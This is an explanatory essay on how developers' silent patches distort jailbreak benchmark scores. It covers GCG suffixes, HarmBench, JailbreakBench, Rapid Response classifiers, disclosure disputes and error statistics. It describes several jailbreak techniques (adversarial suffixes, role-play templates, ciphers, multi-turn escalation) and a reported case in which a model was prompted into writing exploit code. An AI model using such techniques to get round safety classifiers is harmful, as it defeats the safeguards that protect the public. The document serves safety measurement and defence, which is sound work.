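# Benchmarking jailbreak robustness when developers patch the attacks being measured

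## What a jailbreak benchmark measures and why its target changes

Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse some requests, such as those for malware. Many also run filters that screen prompts and responses. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what these safeguards should prevent. Researchers test how well the safeguards hold with jailbreak benchmarks, which are shared collections of harmful requests, attack methods and scoring rules. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a set of rules or another model.

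Researchers compare attack success rates (ASRs) across attacks, defences, models and dates. These comparisons become difficult when a model runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can change it at any time without saying so. If the developer blocks the prompts in a benchmark, the ASR falls, whether or not the model has become harder to attack in general.

A case from 2023 shows the difficulty. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described adversarial suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless characters that make a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. Their algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for suffixes on a downloadable model. Some of these suffixes also work on models that the attacker can reach only through a developer's service. About two months later, in *SmoothLLM*,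 Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed a defence against such attacks and repeated part of the original experiment on undefended models. They made suffixes on Vicuna, a downloadable model, and sent them to five hosted models.

| Target | Original ASR | ASR about two months later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 34.5% | 5.6% |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 34.3% | 28.7% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 31.7% | 24.9% |
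| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 1.6% |

Robey and colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the figure for GPT-4 and, "to some extent", the one for PaLM 2. They thought the most plausible explanation was that OpenAI and Google had patched their models against GCG suffixes. Both companies could have done so, because Zou and colleagues had sent them preliminary results before publication. The case for a patch is much weaker for PaLM 2 than for GPT-4. PaLM 2's score fell by 6.8 points, but GPT-3.5's fell by nearly as much, 5.6 points, and nobody suggested that GPT-3.5 had been patched.

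Even for GPT-4, the explanation remained a guess. Robey and colleagues ran a single trial under OpenAI's usage limits, and they generated new suffixes with the published code, so their attack prompts may have been weaker than the originals. OpenAI might also have updated GPT-4 for reasons unrelated to suffixes. Distinguishing these possibilities would have required sending the same prompts to the July and autumn versions of GPT-4. Outside researchers could see only their prompts and the model's replies, while the July version and any record of what had changed existed only on OpenAI's servers.

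### One benchmark run

A run starts from a list of harmful requests. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), for example, includes a request to design a phishing email that tricks people into giving away their login details. The target will usually refuse the unaltered request, so an attack method turns it into one or more attack prompts. The method may append a suffix, wrap the request in a cover story, or have a second language model rewrite it repeatedly until a version works. The tester sends each attack prompt to the target and collects the responses. The judge then reads each response alongside the original request and decides whether the target did what was requested.

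"Target" here means everything that takes part in answering, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's text). On a hosted service, it also includes the routing that decides which model handles a request and any safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts or responses and block some of them.

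Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define the score for one harmful request as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where y is the request, x₁ to x_N are the attack prompts built from it, f(xᵢ) is the target's response to the i-th prompt, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Averaging over all requests gives the figure that papers report. When Chao and colleagues give an ASR of 34% for one attack on GPT-4, they mean that the attack got a harmful answer to 34 of their 100 requests.

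Studies fill in this formula differently, and the number of attempts matters most. Many papers count a request as broken if any one of several attempts succeeds. If a single attempt works with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. When p is 1% and K is 392, that probability is 98%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, a downloadable model from Meta, in which a new attack had 392 tries at each request and GCG had one. The new attack scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests from another study to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a setting that makes responses very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful. The earlier study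 had measured 31% with one try per request, and its best jailbreak had reached 88%.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the limit on how many tokens (word fragments) a target may generate could also shift the ASR by up to 30% under the simple phrase-matching judges of earlier work. They set the limit at 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench defaults to 150. Studies also use different system prompts and different judges, and two judges can score the same response differently. The requests vary in how clearly they call for prohibited content. Among ten "political activities" prompts in one well-known test set, Chouldechova and colleagues found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's rules if a model complied.

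More generally, they argue that an ASR is an estimate. They compare it to the survival rate in a drug trial, which interests doctors because the trial's patients represent patients outside it. Similarly, a set of attack prompts is useful because it represents the attacks a model will meet in use. Patching can make the set unrepresentative, since a developer who blocks exactly those prompts lowers the ASR but may not make the model any more robust to other attacks.

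### Two attempts at a standard

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both date from 2024, and the models they tested are now several generations old. Their methods have lasted better, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents HarmBench as the standardised framework for this kind of test. Before building HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. They assembled 510 harmful behaviours for the benchmark and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, 9 of them closed. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model was weak against at least one attack.

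JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics to catch false refusals, in which the safeguards block a harmless request. Its public archive of attack prompts and responses lets others rerun an attack exactly. Chao and colleagues built it, according to their abstract, because many earlier results could not be reproduced. They wrote that the papers withheld their prompts, used closed code or relied on "evolving proprietary APIs", the interfaces through which outside programs send prompts to hosted models.

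Both teams used judges that would stay the same. Chao and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 3 70B and found that both agreed with human labels almost equally often (90.3% and 90.7%, respectively). They chose Llama because anyone can download it, whereas OpenAI could change GPT-4. Mazeika and colleagues trained their own downloadable judge for the same reason, noting that closed models "can change under the hood without warning". Neither team could prevent changes to the hosted models they were testing.

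JailbreakBench soon had its own irreproducible result. GCG suffixes had scored 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. After Chao and colleagues released the attack prompts, they reported that success on the GPT models had dropped to about 5%, "likely due to safety patches". Since GPT-4 started at 4%, nearly all of that drop must have come from GPT-3.5. The timing fits a patch, but as in 2023, the evidence is a lower success rate and a plausible cause. The two reports are also not fully independent, because all four SmoothLLM authors were on the JailbreakBench team.

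They also found that a popular role-play template scored 90% on Vicuna and 0% on both GPT models, and thought OpenAI had probably blocked it because it was so well known. Yet the template also scored 0% on Llama 2, which people run from downloaded copies that Meta cannot alter. A score of 0% may simply mean that the model resisted the template from release.

### Who can hold a target still

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run the same test on the same model years later, because the developer can't patch that copy. Results can still vary slightly. Chao and colleagues saw ASRs move by 1 to 3 points when they ran open models through a cloud service instead of on their own machines. Only the developer can keep a hosted model unchanged, so outsiders have to request a fixed version. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated version of GPT-5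 "whose behavior won't change out from under published results".

A model name can be a snapshot, which should always refer to one fixed model, or an alias, which the developer may point at newer models over time. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI moved the alias "chat-latest" to a new model on 24 June 2026 and again on 6 August, and told users to expect regular updates. A tester who used that name in May and again in September was testing different models.

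A model ID does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated version of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a snapshot.

A snapshot does not freeze the whole target either. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a snapshot name, but says in the same document that the surrounding infrastructure can change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the procedure that picks each next word). It describes the resulting differences in behaviour as occasional and minor. That is probably right for most customers, but safety classifiers are a large part of what a jailbreak benchmark tests. A new classifier could completely block an attack that used to succeed often, even though the model's name and weights stay the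 same.

### Three reasons for a lower score

Suppose a tester sends the same 200 attack prompts to the same model name in March and in September, and the ASR falls from 40% to 8%. At least three events could cause this drop.

The developer may have released a new model. If the tester used an alias, the September prompts went to a different model from the March prompts. The newer model may well be more robust, but the comparison does not show whether robustness changed in the March model, which some customers may still be using under its snapshot name.

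The developer may instead have made a general safety update, such as a better classifier for requests about weapons. Such an update should also stop attacks the developer has never seen, so the fall from 40% to 8% would at least partly reflect a real gain.

The last possibility is a patch aimed at a known attack. The developer has seen the 200 prompts, or others like them, and has trained the model to refuse them or added a filter that catches them. This is a silent patch if the developer neither announces the change nor gives the model a new version name. The 8% is then accurate for those 200 prompts but may be badly wrong for reworded versions of them.

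In practice the last two overlap, because a defence built against one attack often helps somewhat against similar ones. Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to withstand GCG, so they knew why it resisted the attack. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time on this model, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat, which is known for its resistance. The training helped against every attack they tried, but it helped less against some that work differently from GCG, including those in which a second language model writes the prompts. Testing with GCG alone would therefore have overstated the model's robustness.

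What a score on a changing target can tell people depends on what they have to decide. Someone reviewing a paper on a new attack has to judge whether the attack exploits a new weakness or only gets around the latest patch. An essay on ICLR Blogposts, the blog of a machine-learning conference, argued in 2025 that reworking a patched attack until it succeeds again contributes very little, because everyone knows that patches leave the underlying vulnerability in place. A defender wants to know whether a drop in attack success rate came from the new defence or from a change the developer made to the underlying system. A company choosing between two hosted models needs to know whether one scored better only because its developer had already seen the test. A regulator may have to rely on a figure for months after the test, and would need to know which system it describes and whether that system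 is still in service.

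## How a jailbreak becomes known to the developer and gets blocked

Outsiders usually have to infer a patch from a fall in the ASR, as they did with GPT-4 in 2023, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one patch with dates and reasons. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting it that got past its safeguards, and the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Because the name stayed the same, benchmarks run on 10 June and 2 July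 would both report results for "Claude Fable 5" despite testing different safeguards.

### How the developer finds out

Developers can learn of jailbreaks when researchers publish them in papers and code archives or users share them on social media. Developers also search for them. Anthropic works with threat-intelligence firms that look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, according to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). A tester should assume that the developer has access to every attack in a public benchmark.

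Researchers can also report an attack privately, as Zou and colleagues did with GCG. This works only if somebody at the company acts on the report. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper of the AI safety non-profit MATS emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that he received only an automated reply. A similar complaint about Anthropic appears in iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from December. A researcher who had described several bypasses in July says that the company does not answer such emails, and according to the headline, a jailbreak still works. If this one person's allegation is true, an attack can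 keep working for months after the developer has heard of it.

Some developers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks that get past its filters on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic estimated that the top reward comes to $520 an hour if a skilled attacker needs about 50 hours to find a good universal jailbreak. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Its main bug bounty now offers much more, $172,000 for exceptional critical findings, according to Pogorelec's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). Contests also produce attacks. Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026)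 describes one with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading companies.

Finally, a developer can find attacks in its own logs. Anthropic runs "offline monitoring", in which classifiers scan conversations afterward. These classifiers can use more time and computing power than the filters that run during a conversation, so they catch some jailbreaks that the filters missed, although too late to stop the response. Anthropic says it uses some of these jailbreaks to improve the filters, within limits set by privacy and data retention.

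This last route creates a problem for anyone testing a hosted model, because every test prompt passes through the developer's servers, even if the tester never publishes it. Nobody outside the company would know whether or when its monitoring had flagged the prompts.

### Where the developer can put a block

The developer can block a known attack in several parts of the target.

| Layer | What the developer does | How fast | What an outsider might notice |
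|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Trains the model further so that it refuses the attack | Usually slowest, because the whole model needs retesting | A new version name, or small changes in unrelated answers |
| System prompt | Adds or rewrites an instruction | Potentially within hours | Differently worded refusals |
| Safety classifier | Retrains the filter or makes it stricter | Often 1 to 10 days at Anthropic | A block notice, or failures on harmless requests about the same topic |
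| Routing | Sends suspect requests to another model | Potentially within hours | Answers of a different style or quality, sometimes with a notice |
| Accounts | Suspends or restricts a user | Potentially within minutes | Errors on one account while others still work |

The classifier figure comes from a developer, while the other speeds are estimates based on how much work each change involves. Anthropic also describes a slower kind of repair, taking weeks to months, for attacks that expose a fundamental weakness and require a new defence technique or a redesign.

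Anthropic's snapshot names do not cover classifiers or routing, so a tester who records the name will still miss some of the changes a developer can make fastest.

Routing can also cause a judge to score the wrong model's response. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A test script that saves only the text of the response may record Opus 4.8's answer as Fable 5's. The judge would then count a refusal by Opus 4.8 as a refusal by Fable 5, or count its compliance as a successful jailbreak of Fable 5.

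Test results can also depend on the account used. Anthropic lets some vetted customers use its models without the real-time classifiers, which their legitimate work would otherwise trigger. Two people can therefore send the same prompt to the same model on the same day and be testing different systems, one with the classifiers and one without. If the developer suspends the test account and the test script counts every failed request as a failed attack, the measured ASR drops to zero from that point on, although other users' attacks may still succeed.

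### Rapid Response

Developers have a method for turning a handful of observed attacks into a general filter. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the view that no defence would stop every jailbreak, since attackers had publicly broken even strong ones within hours of release. They proposed that developers should watch for new attacks and block them quickly. Their best version works as follows:

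1. The developer observes a few successful attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that it can recognise a harmful response after sending it, for instance through a slower review, but not in time to stop it.
2. A language model writes many more attacks like them, a step called jailbreak proliferation. It receives an observed attack, summarises the strategy behind it, and writes a new prompt in the same style for a different harmful request.
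3. The developer retrains an input classifier, which reads each prompt before the main model does. The training data include the observed attacks, the generated ones and harmless prompts.
4. The developer adjusts the classifier's blocking threshold so that the system refuses about as many harmless prompts as before.

To test this, Peng and colleagues took six published attack strategies. One uses a second language model to refine a prompt until it works, another leads the target towards a forbidden topic over several turns, and a third puts the request into a cipher. They also prepared a variant of each strategy that the defence would not see in advance. For the cipher strategy, the defence saw simple letter and number codes, and the unseen variant used Morse code. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each behind the same downloadable input classifier, Llama Guard 2. They used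 the Llama 3 70B judge from JailbreakBench.

They compared five ways of using the observed and generated attacks:

| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Guard Fine-tuning | Retrains the input classifier, as in the steps above |
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns, and the system rejects prompts that match one |
| Embedding | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers and trains a simple statistical classifier on them |
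| Guard Few-shot | Shows the input classifier the five known attacks most similar to the new prompt |
| Defense Prompt | Adds text to the user's prompt that is meant to neutralise the attack |

Guard Fine-tuning did best. After a single example of each strategy, it cut the ASR more than 240-fold (99.6%) on new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold (93.6%) on the unseen variants. Regex also cut the ASR more than 15-fold on the known forms, but it was much less effective on the variants, as expected of a method that matches text.

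When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier on the observed attacks alone, the average ASR over known and unseen forms was 12%. When they added generated examples, with 1,000 generation attempts per strategy, it fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the examples also helped, but less consistently.

These figures come from tests on models from 2024, using attack variations that the researchers chose in advance. Peng and colleagues did not test attackers who knew how the classifier had been retrained, and warn that they might design attacks to evade it. They also think rapid response is a poor fit where a single harmful answer could do great damage, because the developer acts only after some attacks have succeeded.

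The gap between the two reductions matters for benchmarking because a benchmark containing only the known forms would have shown a 240-fold improvement after the patch, when the improvement against modified versions was closer to 15-fold. Both gains are real, but the second better indicates how well the system would resist attackers the following week.

When Anthropic, where Peng was based, released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it would rank newly discovered jailbreaks by severity and use jailbreak proliferation to strengthen its classifiers against them "within days to weeks".

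The company had tested the pipeline on about 16,000 prompts from an earlier exercise in which it had invited people to attack its classifiers. It split the prompts by date and generated variants of those in the earlier half. Training on these variants reduced the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting by date is a fairer test than splitting at random, because a developer can only learn from attacks that have already happened. However, both halves came from the same exercise, so many of the later attacks probably used techniques that had appeared in the earlier half. Anthropic reports that creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, while deployment could add days.

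Given this speed, Anthropic expected highly effective, public universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. Someone who tried every public jailbreak on a random day would then usually find no highly effective universal one, but might find one a week later. The test result would therefore depend as much on the date as on the choice of attacks.

### How much a block covers

A developer can block a single wording, an attack family (all prompts that use the same technique, however they are worded) or a kind of harm. These blocks can produce the same score on a published list of prompts but offer very different protection.

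If a filter recognises only the published prompts and near copies of them, an attacker can often get round it by rephrasing. Guard Fine-tuning is meant to block a whole family of related jailbreaks, and its results on unseen variants suggest that it largely can. An attacker then needs a different technique, or a version of the old one that is far enough from the training examples.

To block a kind of harm, a developer checks what the request or response is about, whatever technique produced it. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic writes down which uses are prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable, and a language model generates example conversations of each kind. Anthropic trains classifiers on these examples and uses the classifiers to check both prompts and responses. A classifier that checks responses can stop weapons instructions whether the attacker used role-play or a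 long series of innocent-looking questions.

Getting past such a block takes much more work, though people have managed it. Anthropic held a public challenge in which participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after they had answered seven questions, the last one took at least three more hours. Anthropic cautions that the classifiers it later deployed were smaller than the ones in the challenge and had to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to break.

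It is harder to tell whether the patch to Fable 5 blocks a kind of harm or a single technique. Anthropic says that the new classifier targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report, which sounds like a block on a kind of harm. But the figure of over 99% applies to "the specific technique" in the report, so it doesn't measure how often a different technique would lead to the same behaviour.

Developers do not always block public jailbreak techniques. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. The developers may have patched each technique in its published form but missed the combinations, or they may never have patched the techniques at all. Outsiders can learn how much a patch blocks only by testing prompts the developer has not seen, both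 from the same family of techniques and from other families aimed at the same harm.

### The cost in false refusals

Broad blocks also stop harmless requests. Anthropic deliberately accepts some of these false refusals so that fewer dangerous requests get through. Its cybersecurity classifiers have what it calls a safety margin, a range of requests that they block even though the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier it added after Amazon's report flags even more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

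Because of the safety margin, an attack can succeed without enabling the most dangerous uses. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it only unlocks behaviour inside the margin, such as finding a vulnerability that other models could also find. It calls one universal if it unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. A benchmark may count both as successes. If most of the benchmark's requests fall inside the margin, a developer can greatly reduce the ASR by widening the margin, with little effect on the most dangerous uses.

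A model's measured ASR can also rise without anyone discovering a new attack. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifiers to block far fewer harmless requests than at launch. Some borderline test requests that the classifiers used to block may now get an answer, so a benchmark containing them could report a higher ASR for the same model name.

The measured increase in false positives depends on which harmless prompts a tester chooses. When Anthropic tested its rapid-response pipeline, false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Peng and colleagues saw only a minimal increase with Guard Fine-tuning, but they measured it on WildChat, a collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. They had also used harmless WildChat prompts to train the classifier, which they acknowledge partly explains the small increase. A patch for a biology jailbreak will mostly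 affect people who ask about biology, so an average over everyday conversations can hide much of the increase.

### Which jailbreaks developers fix first

Developers cannot repair everything at once, and they have had no shared way to rank jailbreaks. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

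- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many different targets and tasks it works on
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

The total sets the minimum level, and assessors may assign a higher one, for example when the developer has no quick way to fix the problem. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would now score zero, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

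Discoverability has the most direct effect on benchmarks. A technique that is already public gets the full score on this axis, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report also named public availability among the factors that determine how and how soon the company responds. If developers follow such rules, they will tend to fix the attacks in public benchmarks before equally powerful private ones, and public benchmarks will make their models look safer than they are.

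The Fable 5 case suggests that outside pressure also matters. Every model Anthropic tested, including several weaker ones, could write the same exploit demonstration that Fable 5 had written for the Amazon researchers. The jailbreak therefore added little or no capability, and it would probably have received a low level on the draft scale. Anthropic still built a new classifier within three weeks, while the US government was restricting access to the model.

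### The dispute over disclosure

Companies' rules for reporting jailbreaks largely determine what outsiders can learn about patches. These rules differ widely, and many reporting programmes require researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to discuss their findings.

| Route | Who can use it | Reward | Can the researcher publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | No, an NDA covers all findings |
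| Anthropic, CBRN weapons | Accepted applicants | $1,500 to $26,000 (as of 2025) | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cybersecurity (Fable 5) | Anyone | None | Yes, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Google | Any user, through feedback buttons and forms | None | No set terms |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by email | None | No set terms |

OpenAI also opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may make case-by-case exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear remedy (OpenAI, 2026).

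Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this system fails both researchers and the public. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release. They write that a researcher who finds a CBRN jailbreak has no safe way to report it to any developer if they are outside the bounty programmes or unwilling to sign the NDA. Those who do sign may be unable to warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Developers also grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, although they have a commercial interest in finding that a jailbreak was not serious. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also contributes to the problem, because a written record of a known danger could help someone suing the company.

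Google's bounty programme for AI products, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google thinks a bounty programme is the wrong format for problems with a model's content and asks users to report them inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote another of Google's reasons, that fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

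The results of Rapid Response support Barton-Cooper and Gleave on attacks that belong to a recognisable family. Google has a stronger case on the underlying weakness, and Anthropic's own plan allows weeks to months for fundamental flaws. But the need for long-term work is a weak reason for having no proper reporting channel, because a developer can block the reported attack now while it works on the cause. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product tools and found no way to describe a method of attack rather than a single bad response, and no way to track a report.

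There is a good case for keeping a jailbreak secret until the developer has fixed it, because anyone can copy a published jailbreak and a hosted model may have millions of users on the day it appears. Some secrecy may be sensible even after the fix, because having the original prompt makes it easier to find variants that the patch misses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this and would let NDAs keep full prompts and harmful responses confidential. They want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed, and to inform governments and other affected developers.

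The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long researchers should stay silent and about what. In ordinary software security, researchers commonly give the maker a limited period, called an embargo, to repair a flaw before they publish it. Anthropic does this when it finds flaws in other people's software. In November 2026 it shortened its standard period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Its CBRN bounty has no such end date. The terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. A jailbreak could be harder to repair completely than a typical software flaw, which would justify a longer embargo, but an indefinite one prevents other researchers from checking whether the repair worked.

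Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, alert every affected developer and set an embargo. They model it on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into the center's process. Its usefulness will depend on whether developers respond to the reports.

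The clearinghouse would also publish how often people find jailbreaks in each model, how severe they are and how long the developer takes to fix them. If it included the date of each fix, benchmark users could check whether a fall in a model's ASR coincided with one. They cannot do this reliably today even for Fable 5, because Anthropic gave the dates of the government's order and the model's return, but not the date it first received Amazon's report.

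## How patching distorts the scores of attacks and defences

A tester who does not know when a developer patched an attack can easily misread its score. To see how, it helps to write down what the score depends on. For one model name and one list of harmful requests, let

S(A, t, J, K)

be the ASR, where A is the set of attack prompts, t is the date of the test, J is the judge and K is the number of attempts allowed per request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, label their ASRs with J and K but not with a date, because they tested downloaded models. On a hosted service, the date matters as much as the judge.

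If a tester sends the same prompts in March and September, with the same judge and number of attempts, only t changes. The difference between the two scores then comes from the target and from chance. Many comparisons also change something else. When Robey and colleagues retested GCG in 2023, for example, they generated new suffixes, so both A and t changed.

### Four errors

The simplest error is to treat an old score as current. If an attack paper reports a score from March and the developer then patches the attack, a reader who relies on that score in September will overestimate how well the attack works. Conversely, a researcher who reruns the prompts in September and gets a much lower score may conclude that the original paper exaggerated, although both results were correct when they were measured.

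A model can also look more robust than it is when its developer has seen the test. Customers usually want to know how well a model would resist attackers who write their own prompts, but a public benchmark measures its robustness to prompts the developer could read. The Rapid Response experiments showed how much the two can differ.

New attacks tend to look stronger than old ones, because developers have had time to patch the old ones. Suppose that a new attack N and an old attack O are both unknown to the developer in March, and that the developer learns of O soon afterwards. With J and K fixed, the lead that N appears to have in September is

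S(N, Sept) − S(O, Sept) = [S(N, March) − S(O, March)] + [fall in O − fall in N].

The first bracket is the comparison the researcher wants, and the second is the advantage N gains from being new. If O would have scored 60% in March and N 50%, and a patch then cuts O to 6% while N stays at 50%, the paper on N will report a 44-point lead for an attack that started 10 points behind. Testing both attacks on a downloaded model removes this advantage if the model is older than both attacks. A model released after O became public may have been trained to refuse it.

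Finally, a benchmark can rank developers by who heard about an attack first. Two models might be equally vulnerable, but one developer learns of the attack in June and patches it within days, while the other learns of it in August. Non-disclosure agreements can lengthen the gap between the two dates. In a July test, the first model scores 6% and the second 60%. The ranking would be fairer if both developers had heard on the same day, because it would then reflect how quickly each responds.

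Patching causes the same errors in tests of defences. A researcher might measure a 60% attack success rate on an undefended hosted model in March, add a new defence, and measure 5% in September. If the developer's own patch had already reduced the undefended model's rate to 6%, the defence lowered it by only one percentage point. The researcher can avoid this error by testing with and without the defence on the same day, although a patch may still leave too few successful attacks to show how well the defence works.

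### An invented example

A tester can estimate how much of a fall in an attack's success rate comes from a patch, and how widely the patch works, by adding two sets of prompts. In a hypothetical example, a researcher tests a hosted model on 100 harmful requests in March, publishes the attack prompts, and repeats the test in September. The researcher also tests unpublished variants that use the same technique in different words, and a control attack that uses an unrelated technique.

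| Attack prompts | March | September | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published prompts | 60% | 6% | 54 points |
| Unpublished variants | 58% | 41% | 17 points |
| Unrelated control attack | 30% | 27% | 3 points |

The control attack fell by 3 points, which serves as the estimate of any general improvement. The variants fell by 17 points, or 14 more than the control, and this extra fall is the effect on the attack family. The published prompts fell by another 37 points on top of that, so

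54 = 37 (specific to the published prompts) + 14 (attack family) + 3 (general).

An attacker who reworded the attack would still succeed on 41% of the requests, but someone who saw only the results for the published prompts would think that the developer had almost eliminated it.

This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that all three scores would have fallen by the same number of points without the patch. If a general update helped more against role-play than against ciphers, for instance, the calculation would attribute part of the update's effect to the patch. Improvements may also be proportional. The control attack lost a tenth of its successes, and if a general update took a tenth off the other two as well, the split would be about 36, 12 and 6 points. The general part would double, but most of the fall would still be specific to the published prompts.

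The calculation also assumes that every score had enough room to fall. A control attack that started at 4% could fall by at most 4 points, even if the same update would have taken 15 points off a stronger attack. The calculation would then wrongly count the other 11 points as an effect on the attack family. The control in the example started at 30%, so it had enough room. However, the published prompts ended close to zero, so a much more thorough patch could have produced almost the same 37 points.

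Chance is a bigger problem with only 100 requests. If the March and September results are independent, the standard error of the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured on n requests, is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For the control attack this gives a standard error of 6.4 points. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 10, so the 3-point fall is well within the noise. Comparing the two results for each request separately does not make the fall significant either. A net fall of 3 points means that at least three requests changed from success to failure. Even if those were the only changes, three changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in four.

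The family effect is also uncertain, at 14 ± 19 points. Only the part specific to the published prompts, at 37 ± 17 points, is clearly larger than zero. On the same assumptions, distinguishing the 14 points from zero would take about 175 requests, and distinguishing the 3 points from zero would take about 1,700.

A tester can detect smaller changes with a small set of requests by using the same ones on both dates and averaging several responses to each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended reporting such paired differences with their standard errors. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows the effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Two models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result when Wang ignored the pairing, by 8 points with pairing, and by 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

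### A similar pattern in real attacks

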